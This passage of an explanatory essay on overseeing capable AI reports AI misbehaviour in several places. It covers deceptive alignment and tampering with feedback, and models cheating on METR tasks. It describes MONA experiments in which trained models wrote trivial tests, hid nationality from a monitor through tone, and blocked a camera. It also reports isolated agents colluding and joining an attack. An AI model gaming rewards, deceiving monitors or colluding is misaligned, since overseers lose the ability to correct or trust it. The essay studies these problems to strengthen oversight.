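In the second, an AI chief executive chooses the best long-term strategy. The individual steps need not improve any measure, and there may be no short explanation of why the strategy is good. It might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies and counter-moves. The company would benefit only if it kept following the strategy, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly.

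Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because too much in the real world is unpredictable. If a strategy depends on twenty independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, all twenty will be right only about 12% of the time. A good planner would revise the strategy as events unfolded, but would then rely less on foresight and more on reacting well.

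They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information were the key to long-term leadership, companies would choose leaders from the extreme top of the range. Christiano thought this was the weakest point in the essay because there are many kinds of cognitive ability, experience matters a great deal, and companies do not always choose the best candidate. Edelman agreed that it might be.

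Another commenter questioned whether the human chief executive would still be in charge. A person can read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in millions of times as much of a large company's data. If short-term AI systems digest this data for a human leader, either the leader misses patterns that a single mind with all the data would see, or the systems' summaries effectively determine the decision. For example, if AI advisers compiled every forecast the grocery directors used to judge the strategy, the directors would make the final decision with little independent basis for it.

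### Whether chaos limits a planner

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, called the first claim a misuse of chaos theory. A chaotic system that stays within a limited range, such as the weather, eventually loses all trace of where it started. But wealth and technology are nowhere near their limits and have grown for a long time without settling down, so an early advantage in them need not fade.

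For example, if two companies start at the same size and one grows by 8% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be a third larger after ten years and 2.3 times as large after thirty. Good and bad years make the exact figures unpredictable, but they do not cancel the difference.

Barak answered that such a system has a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures, and a chaotic part, which is noise over the long run. Complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so the simple rule accounts for most of the long-run accuracy anyone can achieve. Kosoy replied that many processes run at once on different timescales, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what it should do today.

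Barak's answer explains forecasting better than it explains action. A company can outgrow its rival through thousands of good decisions about prices and deliveries without predicting anything ten years ahead. This partly supports Barak and Edelman, because people using short-term AI can make those decisions too. But it also means that an AI with a harmful long-term aim might need only ordinary foresight, if it were much better than people at the short-term work and used what it gained for its own purpose.

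### How short-term training could produce long-term aims

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. His main objection was that long-term aims could arise even if nobody wanted an AI for its long-term planning, and he described two ways this might happen.

In the first, developers train an AI on quick results, such as users' reactions in the first hour, and it learns to tamper with them. The developers later discover the tampering, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back, so they label those cases as bad behaviour and train on them. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will discover later. If it learns the second lesson, it has to consider what people will find out in the coming months, so the correction has lengthened its planning horizon. Repeating the correction lengthens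 the horizon again, until the only tampering left is the kind that people cannot detect or cannot reverse. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this sort if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem for a long time. An AI would be unlikely to hide its tampering perfectly, and a company that used it would suffer the consequences, as it would with a dishonest employee. A commenter replied that companies have an incentive to remove the visible symptom and move on, and that society as a whole would suffer most of the harm, as with climate change. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the company loses money before anyone else is harmed.

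Barak proposed dividing the work among different AI systems, which would propose a feature, write it, test it and measure the result, each with a short-term objective that people could understand. Christiano also expected developers to do this. But he compared the people in charge to laypeople supervising senior software engineers who care only about looking good today. Splitting up the engineers' jobs would not let a layperson settle an argument between two of them.

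Christiano's second route is deceptive alignment. An AI that happens to acquire a long-term aim during training, almost whatever the aim, has a reason to perform well, because poor performance would lead training to change that aim. It would therefore behave in training just like an AI that only wanted to do each task well, and developers could not separate the two by rewarding good behaviour. Christiano gave perhaps a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem that arises soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

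Edelman found this speculative but plausible. He expected training to favour a direct short-term goal, because an AI with a long-term goal has to work out again in each task how to score well, whereas one with a short-term goal can learn this across many tasks. He also argued that deceptive alignment would have to occur extremely consistently to refute the essay, since otherwise people could use the powerful systems that had only short-term goals. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help a great deal, but only if developers could tell which systems had only short-term goals.

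### What METR's time horizons measure

In 2022 a commenter asked Barak whether he was predicting that AI in 2026 would be unable to work mostly on its own for long periods. Barak predicted instead that such an AI would consist of pieces that each made progress people could understand, just as a self-driving car would cross America in many short drives.

AI can now complete much longer tasks than it could then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish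 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the length of task that AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If that trend continued, less than three years from now AI would be able to complete work that takes one person ten years. This would not make it a good ten-year planner, because METR measures how much work a task takes, not how long its results take to arrive. An expert might need only an afternoon to write a recommendation on the port leases, but nobody will know for eight years whether it was right. Most tasks in METR's earlier collection come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score their results immediately.

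The update also included tasks that require more judgement, and AI did worse on them. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI is strongest where people can evaluate the product on its own merits. But these tasks differ from programming both in how clearly success can be tested and in how far ahead the AI must look, so they do not isolate the effect of horizon.

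The exact time horizons are also uncertain. METR's January version of the collection contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that collection. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

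Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same multiple does not always represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

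Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An overseer who saw only the outcomes would have counted the cheating as success and got the higher figure.

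### Forecasting the near future

Forecasting contests come closer to testing foresight. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, they had won by about 20 points.

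Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he judged them close to human performance.

Barak and Edelman's first claim would predict the near tie if the best human forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. But a steadily improving system would also produce a near tie as it caught up with people, before passing them. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether progress had stopped. A direct test would compare strong and weak forecasters on increasingly distant questions to see whether the gap between them closes.

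The contest could not test long-range foresight, because every question had to have an answer by the time Metaculus published the results in December. The bots also didn't have to act on their forecasts or persuade anyone to follow a plan. They are a good example of short-term AI in Barak and Edelman's sense, because each forecast is scored separately. The grocery directors could use such a bot to check next quarter's sales forecast, and could judge how far to trust it from its record on hundreds of similar questions, but no bot has a record they could use to judge a forecast for year eight.

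### Training an AI to look only one step ahead

Even if an AI could find long plans that its overseers cannot judge, developers might be able to train it so that it has no incentive to learn them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to do this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

They are concerned with reward hacking that needs several steps, where at least two of the steps are necessary and neither would be enough alone. Rewarding each step separately, which other researchers had proposed in 2022 as a way to encourage good reasoning, does not prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning still adds up the rewards, so an early step can earn credit for what it makes possible later. If r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, it trains the AI to maximise

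r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. MONA changes this in two ways. It trains the AI to maximise only the reward for the current step, so nothing that happens later can reinforce that step. It then adds the overseer's approval to that reward, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be in future. The AI can therefore still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

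Suppose the grocery AI can either move the stock records to its own system or open a trial depot. The directors' approval is worth 2 points for moving the records and 3 for opening the depot. Moving the records would later let the AI inflate its reports and earn 10 more points, while the depot would earn 4 more. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training favours moving the records by 12 points to 7. MONA, which counts only the approval, favours the depot by 3 points to 2, even if the directors suspect nothing about the records.

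Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three simple settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the AI learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. Both versions tried exploiting trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

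Barak and Edelman had discussed almost the same case in 2022. They considered an AI programmer that writes a faulty test now to make its future tasks easier, and argued that the worry was unfounded because developers would train it on each task separately. The experiment supports their argument for that kind of training. It also shows that the argument depends heavily on keeping the tasks separate, since the trick appeared as soon as training added up rewards over just two steps.

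In the second setting, the AI rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the AI learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. The version trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

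The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a block going in, so an agent that obstructed the camera's view could score twice. Agents trained over longer horizons were more likely to do this. Agents with short horizons did not, but they sometimes failed at the task if the approval was inaccurate. Even with very inaccurate approval, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task without cheating.

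The experiments also showed that developers could easily lose this benefit. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with a trial in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result became the approval. The AI soon learned to pass the nationality to that copy through its tone. MONA works only if approval depends on whether a step looks good in advance, not on what it achieves. Overseers therefore have to give up the evidence from results that Christiano considered so useful.

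These results come from two-step tasks given to a model that is now old, and from a toy grid. They show that the mechanism works, but not that it can produce an AI capable of managing a nine-month project. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. An AI could still write a program that just lists the expected answers, or a strategy paper that misleads the directors. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge accurately, which could severely restrict a very capable system. And MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so an AI that acquired a long-term aim in some other way might still pursue it.

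The main drawback is that the AI will not learn good plans whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move the Go program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. The grocery AI also would not learn to recommend a haulage firm whose benefits appear only in year six, unless the directors could be shown why the firm was a good choice. The directors could ask a research team or a prediction market to judge the step, which would allow more ambitious plans. But a market's forecast that a step will earn a high reward might be correct without showing that the reward would come from cheating.

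Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. How much a company would lose by using MONA later depends on who is right about long-term planning. If foresight fades as quickly as Barak and Edelman believe, a well-advised board can appreciate most valuable plans, and the company would lose little. If Kosoy is right, the company could fall steadily behind competitors that trained their AI on results, and its directors would be under pressure to switch to that kind of training.

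## The limits of human reviewers: time, volume and skill

An overseer can fall behind on work they would understand if they had time to read it. The grocery company's engineers can follow any single change to the ordering program, but the AI may make changes faster than they can read them. After months without a mistake, they may read less carefully, and after years they may no longer know the program well enough to spot a mistake. This can happen while the AI still plans worse than the directors do.

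### Demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides an oversight framework for AI companies that use AI in their own research, but the framework also fits other work. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is how much the overseers could provide with their expertise, hours and tools. Oversight achieved is how much they do provide, which may be less than capacity because a company can save time and money by skipping reviews it has the staff to do. The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved.

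Automation can narrow the gap or widen it. An AI may make fewer errors than the people it replaces, and it leaves detailed logs. A company can also monitor it continuously, which employees would not tolerate. But it produces more work per hour, and the company may respond by employing fewer researchers. Those who stay do less of the work themselves and lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential. The hours that automation saves can also widen the gap if researchers spend them making AI more capable.

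Suppose the grocery AI rewrites 10,000 lines of code a month, and an engineer can carefully read 200 lines an hour. Reviewing all the code takes 50 hours a month, and the company sets aside exactly that much of one engineer's time, so at first the engineer can keep up. The AI's output then doubles every three months, while the engineer's hours stay the same.

| Month | Lines rewritten | Hours of review needed | Gap in hours | Share read carefully |
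|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 6 | 40,000 | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| 9 | 80,000 | 400 | 350 | 13% |
| 12 | 160,000 | 800 | 750 | 6% |

If the engineer tried to read everything, they would have 18 seconds per line at the start and about one second per line after a year.

Suppose an AI writes 10,000 lines of code a month, one line in 1,000 contains a serious fault, and an engineer who reads every line carefully catches 80% of the faults. The engineer misses 2 of the 10 faults in the first month. If the AI's output grows 16-fold over a year and the engineer still reads 10,000 lines a month, 152 of 160 faults get through. Even if the AI made only a sixteenth as many faults per line by then, the engineer would miss nine or ten of the 10 faults each month, because they would read only a sixteenth of the code. To keep the number of missed faults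 at 2, the AI would have to become about 76 times more reliable while its output grew 16-fold.

This assumes that the engineer chooses what to read at random. If a tool picked out the riskiest 6% of the code, and that 6% contained half of the 160 faults, the engineer would catch 64 faults instead of 8.

### Signs that reviewers are stretched

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether scrutiny had fallen in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations by comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. In both periods, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable use of AI. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote as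 many comments as before on nearly three times as much code.

The review rate for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk using automation fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. These are indirect measures of attention. Better code may need fewer comments, and open-source projects may not resemble work inside an AI company.

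The evidence from inside the companies is more anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Someone can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

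The journalist Kelsey Piper expects this to go much further. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), she argues that people do not have enough attention to monitor as many AI researchers as OpenAI and Anthropic hope to run, and that they would mostly read reports that AI systems had written about their own experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

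### Trust and fatigue

The worked example also assumes that the engineer's 50 hours are as effective in the twelfth month as in the first. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, and so is least prepared to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

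Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways that attention fails. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests (approval fatigue). People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues also cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study of experienced developers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

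Approving without reading can be reasonable. Suppose a clerk approves 200 of the grocery AI's purchases a day, and one in 1,000 is bad. A clerk who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time and make about one mistake a week. Reading every order carefully would take all day and rarely change the decision. But a clerk who has stopped reading will also approve a purchase that could ruin the company.

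People can also trust an AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI. In a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, doctors trained in how AI works still followed its wrong advice. In both trials, the doctors had trouble telling when the AI was right.

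### Does skill fade?

One of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues rely on for loss of skill took place in Polish colonoscopy clinics, where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from before AI came into routine use and some from after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

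That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

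| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group, but the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points. The doctors used the AI for only about 90 to 180 examinations each on average, so the trial does not show what years of use would do.

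The risk of losing skills may be greater for people who oversee AI agents than for doctors who use AI in colonoscopy. The doctors still steer the instrument and look at every image, but an engineer who supervises a coding agent may stop writing code, and new staff may never learn how. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average.

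Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approval will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop, but Wen and colleagues' experiment showed that training on hurried judgements can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

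### Ordinary oversight as a safety argument

Some developers rely on ordinary human oversight when they argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that people cannot cause severe harm under default oversight, the usual checks on a company's employees. An AI under similar checks would therefore have to be as stealthy as the stealthiest people to cause such harm, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini was not.

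*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found no case studies or data to support the argument's premise about default oversight. DeepMind had offered only a short paragraph saying that such oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled people, and the reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy.

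They also gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks let a bad change through even though the company's staff had hidden nothing.

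The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well ordinary oversight catches deliberate sabotage. They do show that a harmful change doesn't need to stay hidden for long to cause large losses. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so an inspection the next morning would have come too late.

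### Getting more from the same reviewers

Companies can make better use of their reviewers' hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer does not sway them. An agent can group related actions for a single review and act without approval within fixed limits, so that reviewers can focus on the decisions that need them. Working regularly without AI helps reviewers keep their skills, and breaks and rotation between tasks reduce fatigue. Reviewers should also not benefit when the AI's work goes ahead.

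A company can measure attention by planting known errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If the grocery company slipped four bad purchases a day into the clerk's 200, the clerk would have a reason to keep reading. After 25 days, the company could use the 100 planted purchases to estimate how often the clerk misses bad ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is also subject to Goodhart's law. The clerk might, for example, learn to recognise planted errors and miss real ones.

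Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt without any of this, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan while the user tries to follow it, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The Norwegian trial suggests that loss of skill is not inevitable, but even an alert and skilled engineer can read only 10,000 lines in 50 hours.

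### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies should not build on research that none of their staff understand. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for work that AI may have largely produced.

1. The auditors, who are as qualified as the company's own experts, learn its systems and follow its experiments, code changes and planned releases.
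2. They choose a contribution to audit, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review.
3. They study the work before they tell the team, then arrange a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
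5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain the work and must have understood it when the company approved it.
6. After a failure, the company pauses further development of the work and the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work.

A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, and failures don't count against anyone in performance reviews. A team must know the design, code and research process thoroughly and be familiar with the results, but it doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can.

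The auditors only need to examine a sample. If a share p of the company's contributions would fail, n random audits will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% would fail, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance, and the company has a 42% chance of passing the first 17. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous gap.

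No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but not to testing what their staff understand. Even people who understand a piece of work can miss a fault in it, but the audits would address the problem of volume. If the grocery engineer can understand only 10,000 lines a month, the company would have to hire more engineers or use less of the AI's code.

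### Slowing development

A company can also reduce the demand for oversight by developing AI more slowly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to other work, including alignment. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the delay temporarily reduces demand, and the staff moves could increase capacity.

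The delay gives Anthropic's staff six more weeks to prepare for this model, but other research continues in the meantime, as does work at other companies. Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

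Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new AI model in their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

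Pausing an AI once matters less than slowing the growth of its output. If the grocery AI stopped for six weeks, the engineer could catch up on some reading, but the gap would grow as quickly as before once it restarted. If its output doubled every six months instead of every three, it would grow to 4 times its size in a year instead of 16.

### Competition and shared rules

The main objection to both audits and delays is that competition rewards companies that skip them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

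Suppose two companies each decide whether to carry out audits. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first company.

| | Rival audits | Rival skips audits |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 4 | 1 |
| Company skips audits | 5 | 2 |

A company scores one point more by skipping audits, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and score 2 points each, although each would score 4 if both did the audits.

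A shared rule can change this. If a regulator penalizes skipping an audit by more than one point, each company does better by auditing, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only a quarter of offenders, the penalty must be more than four points. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead companies to weaken their audits, and consider external rules that bind all competitors the strongest protection. They also point out that a company has its own reasons to keep understanding what it builds. In the example, a company that valued this understanding at more than one point would audit even without a rule.

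National rules leave the same problem between countries. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI research. Lifland and his colleagues think that slowing development for as many years as they have in mind would probably require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

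## Critique and debate: using AI to help a weaker judge

Slowing AI development gives overseers more time, but overseers can also use AI to do some of the checking. Suppose one sentence in a 300-page port lease could bankrupt the grocery company. The directors would have to read the whole lease to be sure of finding it. If a second AI, a critic, quotes the sentence and explains the danger, the directors only have to read that sentence and decide whether the critic is right.

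A critic's failure to find a convincing objection is also evidence that a strategy is good, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the critic is. Suppose half of the AI's strategies are good, and the critic raises a convincing objection to 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. If it raises no objection to a strategy, there is a 90% chance that the strategy is good. If the critic catches only 30% of the bad strategies, that chance falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% chance before the review.

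Critics also make mistakes, and rewarding them for finding flaws gives them an incentive to invent some. The directors then have to judge the objections as well as the lease, and they may need help with those too.

### A debate about a lease

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that the first AI answer its critic, the critic reply, and so on until the judge can settle the remaining disagreement. In the simplest version, a zero-sum game, two AI debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information.

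Suppose the directors ask whether the company could leave one of the port leases after five years for less than £1 million.

1. Debater A answers yes and debater B answers no.
2. A quotes clause 14, which lets the tenant leave after five years for a fee of £400,000.
3. B quotes a schedule that requires a departing tenant to restore the site, and a surveyor's estimate that this would cost £6 million.
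4. A quotes a later paragraph that caps the tenant's restoration costs at £500,000.
5. B quotes the lease's definitions, which show that the cap excludes refrigeration equipment. This accounts for £5 million of the estimate.
6. A has no reply. The directors read the definition, see that B is right and declare B the winner.

The directors would have said yes after the second step, no after the third and yes again after the fourth. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

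The directors have read only a few passages. If a debate has six turns, with ten possible statements at each, there are a million possible debates, and the directors saw one. That one is good evidence if both debaters are strong, because either would have used a better argument if it had one. Similarly, a novice watching two Go masters cannot evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

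Debate is mainly a training method. An AI debates a copy of itself many times, and training reinforces whatever wins. Afterwards, developers can use the AI's first answer without holding a debate. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is false, training rewards persuasive lies.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues compared debate to the complexity classes P and NP. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, and a judge who checks a single AI's answers can solve problems in NP. If a second AI may reply, the judge can settle some harder problems, and each further turn extends the range. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class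 of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose debater A claims there are 169. A must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. If A gives the correct figure of 95 for the numbers below 500, it has to claim 74 for the rest, when there are 73. Debater B points to the upper half, and A has to divide that in two. After about ten rounds, A is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 961 is prime. The judge checks that 961 is 31 × 31, and A loses. For a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, the debate would take about 100 rounds, and the judge would still only have to check the sums and test one number.

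The theorem makes strong assumptions. The judge must correctly answer the question left at the end of the debate. B must know which half contains the error, which for 10³⁰ numbers means knowing how many primes there are in enormous ranges. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect AI to solve every problem in PSPACE, but they think it suggests that the judge's ability need not limit a system's training.

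Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. They also expect AI's main advantage over people to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not, rather than from computation.

They then studied what happens when the judge makes mistakes. They constructed problems on which debaters with a judge who is always right propose at most d wrong answers before learning the task. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of wrong answers grows at least in proportion to d × k. When an AI instead learns from answers supplied as correct, k errors in those answers add little more than k to its own mistakes. These are worst cases, but they show that a judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough.

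### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unprompted in early experiments with debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates it with a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Debater A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Debater B knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. If B guesses, it will probably choose a range with no factor, and A will win.

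An argument for a ten-year strategy could have the same weakness. An experienced critic might be confident that a 400-page forecast is too optimistic, yet be unable to say which of its assumptions is wrong.

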